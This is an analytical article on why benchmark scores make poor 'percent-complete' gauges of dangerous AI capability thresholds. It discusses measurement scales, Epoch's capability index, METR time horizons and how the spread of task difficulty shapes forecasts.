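# Benchmark percentages and forecasts of dangerous AI capability thresholds

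## Benchmark scores, danger thresholds and the inference from one to the other

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The score is the percentage of tasks a model gets right. AI companies and governments also want to know when models will be able to help someone build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. They call the levels of ability that worry them capability thresholds. Thresholds are hard to observe, but new scores appear with every new model, so people tend to use the scores to estimate how close models are to a threshold. They take a score of 80 percent to mean that a model is four fifths of the way there, and they predict when models will reach the threshold from how fast scores have been rising.

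Percent-complete reasoning means treating a benchmark score as the fraction of the way to a capability threshold, and extrapolating from it the date when the threshold will be reached. This can make danger look either nearer or further away than it is.

### How a benchmark works

The designers of a benchmark choose a subject, write or collect tasks, set a correct answer or an automatic check for each one, and decide how to add up the results. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory work with viruses. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forecast, OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 percent on it, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own fields.

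Both numbers depend on which questions the designers wrote. With more easy questions in the set, o3 and the virologists would all have scored higher without knowing any more virology. The percentage therefore reflects both the model and the question set, which already makes it unclear what kind of scale it is.

A score also differs from the ability it is meant to measure, partly by chance. If 300 tasks are a random sample of everything the designers could have asked, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. In an October 2024 review of the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best work, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this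 had hidden much ability, but any bias would have lowered the scores. Scores can also be too high. *AI and Biological Risk* describes biology tasks that were meant to test reasoning and the use of software tools, but on which Anthropic's models drew on knowledge they already had.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. On a 100-task benchmark, scores of 97 and 98 differ by one task, and chance alone moves a score in that range by almost two points. The models may still be improving quickly, but the benchmark has no tasks left that could show the improvement.

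### Capability thresholds and rule-out tests

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in a safety policy or a forecast, at which a model could cause or enable serious harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective from July 2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, which covers novel weapons, if it can substitute for scarce experts. A team with millions of dollars could then use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

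OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means relative to what the same people could do with the tools of 2021. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit flaws unknown to the defenders "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

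OpenAI (2026) described this framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI was still applying the Critical level on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that level for cybersecurity.

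These definitions concern what people could do with a model that they could not do without it, or what a model could do to real systems, and none of them contains a benchmark score. They are loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them, and models might reach those two points years apart. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine that a model has passed a threshold. The definitions also change. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for substantially helping the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. It revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and the version in force from July concerns replacing scarce experts.

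Companies use test scores to help make decisions before each release. In a rule-out test, evaluators treat a low score as evidence that a model is below a capability threshold. They pick a task that is easier than the dangerous act, or a necessary part of it, so a model that fails the task presumably could not carry out the whole act. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for a group of automated tests. If a model stays below them, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. The group can also order deeper testing, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model or laboratory studies, and OpenAI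 leaves the final determination to "holistic judgment".

A low benchmark score can show that a model lacks something a dangerous act requires, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has crossed the danger threshold. The model may be well past the threshold, just short of it, or held back by a skill that nobody tested. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so needed more subjective assessments than the company would like.

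Low scores can mislead too. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to get work out of it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single line, with the AI system's true level at *y* and the threshold at *y*\*. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that the system has demonstrated on any test. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the line, at a rate *k*, the probability of missing a crossing is exp(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*)). With *k* equal to 1, a system has a 37 percent chance of going unnoticed one unit past the threshold and a 14 percent chance two units past it. Bova and colleagues assume that a system fails every test above its true level, so their evaluators can underestimate danger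 but never overestimate it. People who extrapolate from benchmark scores may err in either direction.

### The argument and its four assumptions

Take an invented benchmark of 100 tasks related to biological weapons. Four years ago the best model scored zero, and today the best model scores 80 percent. A forecaster notes that the score has risen by 20 points a year and that 20 points remain, and concludes that there is one year to go:

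years left = years so far × (points left ÷ points gained) = 4 × (20 ÷ 80) = 1

The arithmetic is fine. To get from it to a date for the danger, the forecaster needs four assumptions:

1. Equal score gains are equal steps in capability.
2. A full score coincides with the threshold.
3. The past pace continues.
4. The task set is fixed and covers what makes the capability dangerous.

The forecaster relies on Assumption 1 when treating the last 20 points as the same amount of work as any earlier 20. If the unsolved tasks are the hard ones, and each point now takes three times as much improvement as before, the one-year forecast becomes three years. But if the model fails all 20 tasks for the same reason, such as an inability to read images of laboratory results, a single new model could solve them all in a few months.

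Assumption 2 puts the danger at 100 percent. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, this one crossed the threshold a year ago. The virology test suggests that such a case is realistic. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that o3, which scored 43.8 percent, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions chosen to match their specialties. Reading that score as "not yet halfway" would have made the danger seem too distant. A score can also make the danger seem too close. The same forecast cautions that results on this test do not translate directly into real-world capability, and a model with a perfect score might still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. The threshold would then lie beyond the end of the scale, at a distance the benchmark cannot measure.

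Assumption 3 is that the score rises 20 points a year. At half that pace the wait is two years, and at double the pace it is six months. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that automate AI research enough to double the overall rate of AI progress, and Anthropic warns that the other threats could then develop very quickly. A model that crossed this threshold would make the forecasts for all the other thresholds unreliable.

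Assumption 4 concerns the 100 tasks themselves. If the designers add 50 harder ones and the model solves none of them, its score drops to 53 percent and the formula gives three and a half years, even though the model has not changed. The forecast depends just as much on what the tasks cover. OpenAI tests models on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release. Models could answer every question in a benchmark that covered only the first two stages and still be useless for the other three. A benchmark could also contain tasks that an attacker does not need. If ten of the 20 unsolved tasks are of that kind, the model is only ten points from the threshold, and the forecast falls from one year to six months.

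These errors can cancel out. Suppose the remaining points are three times as hard to gain, progress doubles in speed, and the threshold is at 90 percent. The true wait is then nine months, so the forecast of one year looks fairly accurate even though three of its four assumptions were wrong. One successful forecast is therefore weak evidence for the method behind it.

Some software projects similarly stay "90 percent complete" for months, because the remaining work is harder than the finished work or because nobody had listed all of it. Managers' records of these projects provide evidence of how badly people judge the last part of a job. However, a software project has an agreed finish, while a dangerous capability may arrive before models score 100 percent on a benchmark or long after.

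### What the errors cost

If a policymaker believes that a threshold is nearer than it is, burdensome precautions come too early. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to the far more burdensome step of halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A government that announces a crossing "next year" three years in a row will also have trouble getting people to listen to its next warning.

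If the policymaker believes the threshold is further away than it is, models cross it before the safeguards and laws are ready. For example, a safeguard that takes two years to develop will not be ready in time if the policymaker has only one year of warning. Bova and colleagues warn that severe underestimates of dangerous capabilities would probably leave people unprepared to respond. The harms in question are very large. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

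Being late and being early are not equally bad, so the most likely date is usually the wrong one to plan for. Suppose each year of being late is nine times as bad as each year of being early. The expected loss is then lowest if the safeguards are ready on the date by which there is a 10 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold. To find that date, a policymaker has to know how widely the possible dates are spread, which "one year to go" leaves out.

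## What kind of scale a benchmark score is

The forecaster's answer of one year depends on Assumption 1, that equal score gains are equal steps in capability. Psychologists faced the same problem with exams and intelligence tests long before anyone tested AI models, and they developed terms to describe it.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types by the arithmetic they allow. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a proposal for testing very capable AI systems, still uses them. On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives a ranking but not the size of the gaps. In a race, for example, the runner in second place may have lost by a hundredth of a second or by a minute.

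On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on this scale is just the point where water freezes. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that people build such scales by picking familiar reference points, such as freezing and boiling, and then working out which operations make sense between them. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so twice the number means twice the quantity. Length and temperature in kelvin are both measured on ratio scales.

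The forecaster's formula divides one difference by another. This is meaningful on an interval scale but not on an ordinal one, so Assumption 1 amounts to assuming that benchmark scores measure capability on an interval scale.

As a count of solved tasks, a benchmark score is a ratio scale: 80 solved tasks are twice as many as 40. But in the August essay *General capability*, Lewis (2026) points out that hardly anyone cares about the count. People want to infer from the score the ability that the designers meant to test, and from that ability whatever they are worried about. Both steps usually preserve rankings: if you beat me on a maths test, you are probably better at maths. They preserve differences only if both links are almost exact. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Speed also helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10 percent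 faster is not 10 percent better at football.

### Why a mixed bag of tasks can only rank

The researcher Lizka Vaintrob argued in February 2026 that most AI benchmarks cannot support claims about distance. She calls them grab-bags, meaning collections of tasks scored by the fraction that a model completes. The designers' choice of tasks and weights stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. If 40 tasks are about equally difficult, a model that improves slightly past that level gains all 40.

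Vaintrob accepts such scores for loose rankings and for tracking milestones, such as whether any model can do something yet. She rejects statements like "we're more than halfway to superhuman coding", and she would not infer a slowdown or speed-up from the shape of a score curve.

Her main example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems that its designers sorted into tiers. A model that solves half of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. If the best score then rises by 20 points, or 60 problems, a new training method may have made models much better at mathematics in general, or one model may have learned a technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the problems to find out which happened.

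Even the ranking of two models can depend on how many problems of each difficulty the benchmark's designers wrote. Vaintrob compares two of Google's Gemini 3 models. One solved about 40 percent of the problems in the first three tiers and 20 percent of those in the fourth and hardest. The other solved 60 percent in the first three tiers and about 5 percent in the fourth.

FrontierMath has since become nearly saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. FrontierMath's problems all have known answers, so its scale stops short of open problems. A reader who took 98 percent to mean that the model was close to the limit of mathematical ability would therefore have underestimated it.

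### Epoch's index and its formula

If one set of tasks is arbitrary, a natural remedy is to combine many. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded, sets out the method. The method belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer ability and task difficulty together from patterns of right and wrong answers. Someone who answers hard questions correctly is probably able, and a question is probably hard if only able people get it right.

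Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it were a single question:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α*b*(*Cm* − *Db*))

Here *Cm* is the capability of model *m*, and *Db* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The slope α*b* sets how steeply the score climbs as capability passes difficulty, and it is low for a benchmark whose tasks range from very easy to very hard. σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

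Ho and colleagues chose an S-shape because they expect scores to rise roughly in line with capability when a benchmark's difficulty suits the models, and to flatten out when it is far too hard or far too easy for them. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The data don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch later changed the units, and Lewis gives the same model's score as 150. An interval scale can have an arbitrary zero and unit, as Celsius does.

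With a slope of 1, equal steps in capability produce these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Points gained over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | |
| −2 | 12% | 7 |
| −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 |

Going from 27 to 50 percent takes one unit of capability, and going from 50 to 88 takes two. Suppose models gain one unit a year. A forecaster who sees the score rise from 50 to 73 in a year, and expects it to keep gaining points at that rate, will predict a score of 98 in about 13 months, but reaching it takes three years. After a rise from 5 to 12, the same forecaster would expect reaching 88 to take more than ten years, when it takes four. If this curve is right, percent-complete reasoning makes the top of a benchmark look too near when the score is high and too far away when it is low. It also means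 that models would never reach exactly 100 percent, because no finite capability produces that score.

The same scale is also called log-odds, because it is the natural logarithm of the odds that a model solves a task. A score of 50 percent means even odds and a log-odds of zero. At 90 percent the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.20. At 99 percent the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are 4.60. The nine points from 90 to 99 are therefore a larger step (2.40) than the forty points from 50 to 90 (2.20).

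### Where the intervals come from

Lewis objects that these intervals only reflect the choice of the logistic curve, and that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. The cumulative normal curve, which is derived from the bell curve, is also S-shaped. Once stretched to match, it never differs from the logistic by more than about one percentage point, which is less than the chance error in a score from 300 tasks. On the normal curve, though, going from 50 to 90 percent is a step of 1.28 and going from 90 to 99 is a step of 1.04, so the second step is now the smaller one.

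Suppose models took two years to get from 50 to 90 percent. If the percentage keeps rising at the same rate, they will reach 99 percent in about five months. If progress is steady on the normal scale, they will take 20 months, and on the logistic scale 26 months. The last few points take longer on either scale than under straight extrapolation, but a forecaster cannot tell from the benchmark which scale to use. *Artificiality's First Exam* cites a general version of this result from the psychometrician Frederic Lord in 1975, that you can stretch or squeeze the ability scale in any way that preserves the order and get an equally valid model.

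Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve matters much for the broad picture. Each model's rank correlates with its index value at about 0.97, and replacing the values with ranks hardly changes the chart of progress. He worries more about the benchmarks. People write new benchmarks to separate current models, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure. If new benchmarks separate models more sharply, the same improvement in a model produces a bigger jump in score. The slopes in Epoch's formula are meant to correct for this, but the correction works only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the index again gives only a ranking.

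Epoch's index has risen faster since about mid-2024, when companies began releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out at about the same time. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Part of the speed-up could therefore come from testing the models on skills they had just gained, though he calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

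The dispute matters for Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, because a doubled rate of progress has no meaning unless progress is measured in equal units. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its central conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's progress on Epoch's index since October 2025. METR also had other evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. To the extent that the estimate rests on the index, it assumes that a unit on the index represents the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024.

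Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot capture what a model can do. They used one because it was the simplest thing to try, and they defend it by its results. The index ranks models in roughly the order that people who use them would, and it predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Its errors also make sense. Some of Anthropic's models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, which suggests that the company concentrates on code. *Messier* (2026), which pools results from many tests of AI agents, gives independent support. A separate item response fit to its own data ranked 74 models much as Epoch does, with a rank correlation of 0.84. These results are good evidence for the order of the models, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the distances between them.

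Models also rank differently depending on the subject tested. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but its 164 on software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. For someone worried about attacks on computer systems, the software engineering score is more relevant than the overall one.

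### Task length as a measure of ability

METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 percent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions as the models and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people attempted each of the 228 tasks. METR had no valid times for 29 percent of the tasks, often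 because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a logistic curve for each model *j*:

log-odds of success = α*j* − β*j* × log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, α*j* reflects how strong the model is, and β*j* is the amount by which its log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50 percent horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side equals zero. Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. It completes about 65 percent of one-hour tasks, 35 percent of four-hour tasks and 23 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is only 24 minutes.

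A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The times come from people who are new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

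The formula closely resembles Epoch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of estimated difficulty. The method's main attraction is that METR measures difficulty independently, by timing people, while Epoch has to infer it from the models' own scores. Vaintrob counts the time horizon among the few measures with natural units. Employers pay for hours of skilled work, so a time horizon has a meaning outside the benchmark that a score of 166 index points lacks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though she works at METR.

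The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues' index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the comparison, the median benchmark explained 62 percent.

### What counts as an equal step in time

Lewis found a simpler relationship, in which the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes. About six percentage points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so when a model goes from 50 to 80 percent, its horizon multiplies by about 32. The same test results therefore look like steady progress when plotted as scores and explosive growth when plotted as hours.

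Lewis thinks it more natural to assume that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. On that view, each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in capability. A doctoral student in mathematics may finish in an hour a problem that would take an outsider weeks with the textbooks, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times as able. Treating each added hour as an equal step also makes the recent past look very strange. Lewis gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, as 719. The gain of 426 minutes would then be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to and including Opus 4.5. But Lewis admits that the numbers work either way and that the choice is partly a matter of taste.

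The choice matters a great deal for a forecaster. Some people treat a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, as a milestone. A model with a horizon of 40 hours is 24 percent of the way there in hours. If its horizon grew from 20 to 40 hours over the last 3.6 months and keeps growing by 20 hours every 3.6 months, the milestone is almost two years away. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the milestone is about seven months away. Here, reasoning from the percentage completed makes the milestone look much too distant.

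Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty for AI models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. For most lengths, difficulty rose about equally with each doubling, but between two and 30 minutes it hardly rose at all. A model that gets from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that gets from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiplied their horizons by ten. The flexible curve also predicted results better than the straight line on tasks left out of the fit. So even the logarithm of time is an interval scale only over some ranges, which were not known before this test.

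Lewis also doubts that the time horizon independently confirms the speed-up in Epoch's index. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly very short software actions, and most of the rest come from a collection of longer tasks. Progress appears to accelerate just as models move from the first group to the second. A long task consists of many short actions, so a small gain in reliability on each action produces a large gain on the whole task. Two charts whose task sets have a similar transition could therefore show a speed-up at the same time, even if the pace of AI progress hadn't changed.

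### The upper end of the time horizon

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the suite contains tasks that the model fails. As models improved in 2026, there were fewer of those tasks. The suite had few very long tasks, and their times were more often guessed. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

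Choices in the analysis also changed the figure. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that excluding the public tasks, roughly 15 percent of the total, cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent. Correcting errors in the human times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent cut.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. A percentage score doesn't show this kind of saturation, because 85 percent looks as precise as 50. The time horizon's widening interval at least shows it.

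Harder tasks are slow to make. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects such tasks to be replaced by measures that take less work and aren't expressed in human hours. The commenter thinks METR might then be able to say how much AI speeds up research, but not whether a time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

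METR published a longer suite on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

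The new suite also has open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week therefore applies mostly to software tasks that a program can mark. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a virology laboratory task the same model could handle.

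### Forecasting without equal units

A forecaster needs a scale on which progress has been regular enough to extend, but it doesn't have to be an interval scale of capability. If danger begins at a known score, a model crosses that score on the same day whether the chart shows percentages, log-odds or hours. There is a stronger case for regular progress on Epoch's index and on the logarithm of the time horizon than on raw percentages. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Nguyen and Fithian criticize how METR estimates its horizons, but they accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

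The growth rate is also more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 changes a forecast date by a little over four months. It matters far more for a rule-out test, which depends on whether a model is above or below a threshold today.

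ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and real progress has been faster than the chart shows.

Even with a regular trend, forecasting when AI will reach a threshold requires a threshold value on the same scale, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines its thresholds in index points or hours. Lewis compares this to the early days of thermometers, when mercury and alcohol gave slightly different temperatures because they expanded differently. Physicists eventually reconciled them with a theory of heat, but they had freezing and boiling points to calibrate against from the start. Measurements of AI have few such fixed points. Lewis advises asking about the particular danger in its own terms rather than how capable AI is in general. For cyberattacks, that means looking at incidents, insurance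 premiums and newly disclosed software flaws alongside the test scores.

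## How the spread of task difficulty shapes the time that remains

The length of task that AI models can complete has doubled at a fairly steady rate, but benchmark scores need not rise steadily. A score rises quickly when models reach a length at which the benchmark has many tasks, and slowly where it has few. To estimate from a score when models will reach a capability threshold, a forecaster therefore has to know how many tasks the benchmark has at each length.

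### Three distributions of task length

Suppose an AI model solves every task up to length *h* and fails every longer one. Its score is then the percentage of tasks no longer than *h*. Suppose also that *h* doubles every period *T*, which is about 3.6 months at the recent pace on software tasks.

A log-uniform distribution has the same number of tasks in every doubling of length. For example, a benchmark with 100 tasks ranging from one minute to 17 hours spans ten doublings, so it has ten tasks of one to two minutes, ten of two to four minutes, and so on. Each period *T* then adds ten points, and because the last ten points take as long as any other ten, straight-line extrapolation gives the right date.

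In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of task length follows a bell curve, so most tasks are of middling length. The spread *s* is the standard deviation of that curve, measured in doublings. With a median of one hour and a spread of three doublings, about two thirds of the tasks take between 7.5 minutes and eight hours. The score follows the cumulative normal curve, so it takes 1.28*s* doublings to go from 50 to 90 percent, 1.04*s* to go from 90 to 99, and 0.76*s* to go from 99 to 99.9. With a spread of three, these steps take 3.8*T*, 3.1*T* and 2.3*T*. As with the logistic curve, straight-line extrapolation underestimates the time to reach the top of the benchmark from a high score and overestimates it from a low one.

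A power law has a much heavier tail. With an exponent of 1 and a shortest task of one minute, a tenth of the tasks take longer than ten minutes and a hundredth take longer than 100 minutes. Each doubling of *h* halves the number of unsolved tasks. The score reaches 90 percent at 3.3*T* and 99 percent at 6.6*T*. A straight line from the start through the 90 percent point would reach 99 percent at 3.7*T*. A forecaster who extrapolates this line at 90 percent expects to wait another 0.3*T*, but the actual wait is ten times as long.

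In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy described this pattern in self-driving cars, which he worked on at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. He called it a "march of nines". Getting from 90 to 99 percent reliability adds one nine, getting from 99 to 99.9 percent adds another, and he said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

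### How the growth of capability changes the answer

All these numbers assume that *h* keeps doubling. If it instead grows by the same number of minutes in every period, the last points take much longer. In the power-law benchmark, *h* has to grow from one minute to ten for a score of 90 percent, a gain of nine minutes. For 99 percent it has to reach 100 minutes, a gain of 99, so 99 percent takes eleven times as long as 90 percent. Progress on the log-uniform benchmark now slows near the end too. *h* grows from one minute to 512 over the first 90 points and from 512 to 1,024 over the last ten, so the last ten points take about as long as the first 90.

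Each number in this table is the time from 90 to 99 percent divided by the time from 1 to 90 percent. A straight-line forecast would give 0.1 in every case.

| Distribution of task length | *h* keeps doubling | *h* grows by equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, ten doublings | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lognormal, spread of three doublings | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Power law, exponent 1 | 1.0 | 10 |

The last few percent take very long only when a heavy tail of hard tasks combines with slow growth. People who warn about a long wait usually point to the tail, but with steady doubling, even a power law only makes the second nine (90 to 99 percent) take as long as the first. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly in hours, say from zero to 100, steady doubling makes the finish very fast. With a doubling time of *T*, the score takes 5.6*T* to go from 1 to 50 percent and only one more *T* to reach 100.

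The measurements so far favour doubling. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports METR's estimates as a doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) found a doubling time of about six months from AI models' results on several benchmarks. They relied on METR's timings of people to convert difficulty into hours, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

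Growth in time horizons could still slow. Tadepalli's central estimate is that better algorithms account for 46 percent of this growth, and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about eight months, but growth would still be exponential. For growth to be linear, each doubling would have to take twice as long as the one before. Growth could also speed up. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI that helps with AI research sets off a self-sustaining acceleration, even with no extra computing power or human researchers, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

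### Tasks that designers leave out

Esposito and Zhang point out in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that designers choose tasks that have a clear answer and that someone can check, rather than drawing at random from everything people do in a field. Long tasks are also expensive to time. The resulting benchmark is truncated, meaning that it leaves out tasks above some length even though the field includes them.

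Suppose task lengths in a field follow the power law above, and a benchmark's designers leave out the tenth of tasks that take longer than ten minutes. The score then reaches 90 percent at 2.4*T*, 99 percent at 3.2*T* and 100 percent at 3.3*T*. The last points come quickly, and readers can't tell from the score curve that the longest tasks are missing. When those tasks are counted, models don't solve 99 percent of the field's tasks until 6.6*T*.

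Real task sets contain few long tasks. When METR studied experienced programmers in early 2025, it asked them for issues that would take at most two hours, and the longest took ten hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 computer-use tasks for AI models, has none longer than six hours. METR's time-horizon suite contains 31 tasks with estimated lengths of eight hours or more, but Tadepalli notes that only five of those lengths come from people who completed the task, and that the longest is 18.5 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a post about an earlier version of the suite, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that many of its time horizons for other fields are longer than the longest tasks in the benchmarks.

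Analysts can also drop the hardest tasks after models have been tested. Liu and colleagues estimated task lengths for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but excluded every challenge that no model had solved. This was reasonable because when every model fails a task, the results don't show how much harder it is than the others. But someone forecasting the last part of the benchmark most needs to know about those tasks.

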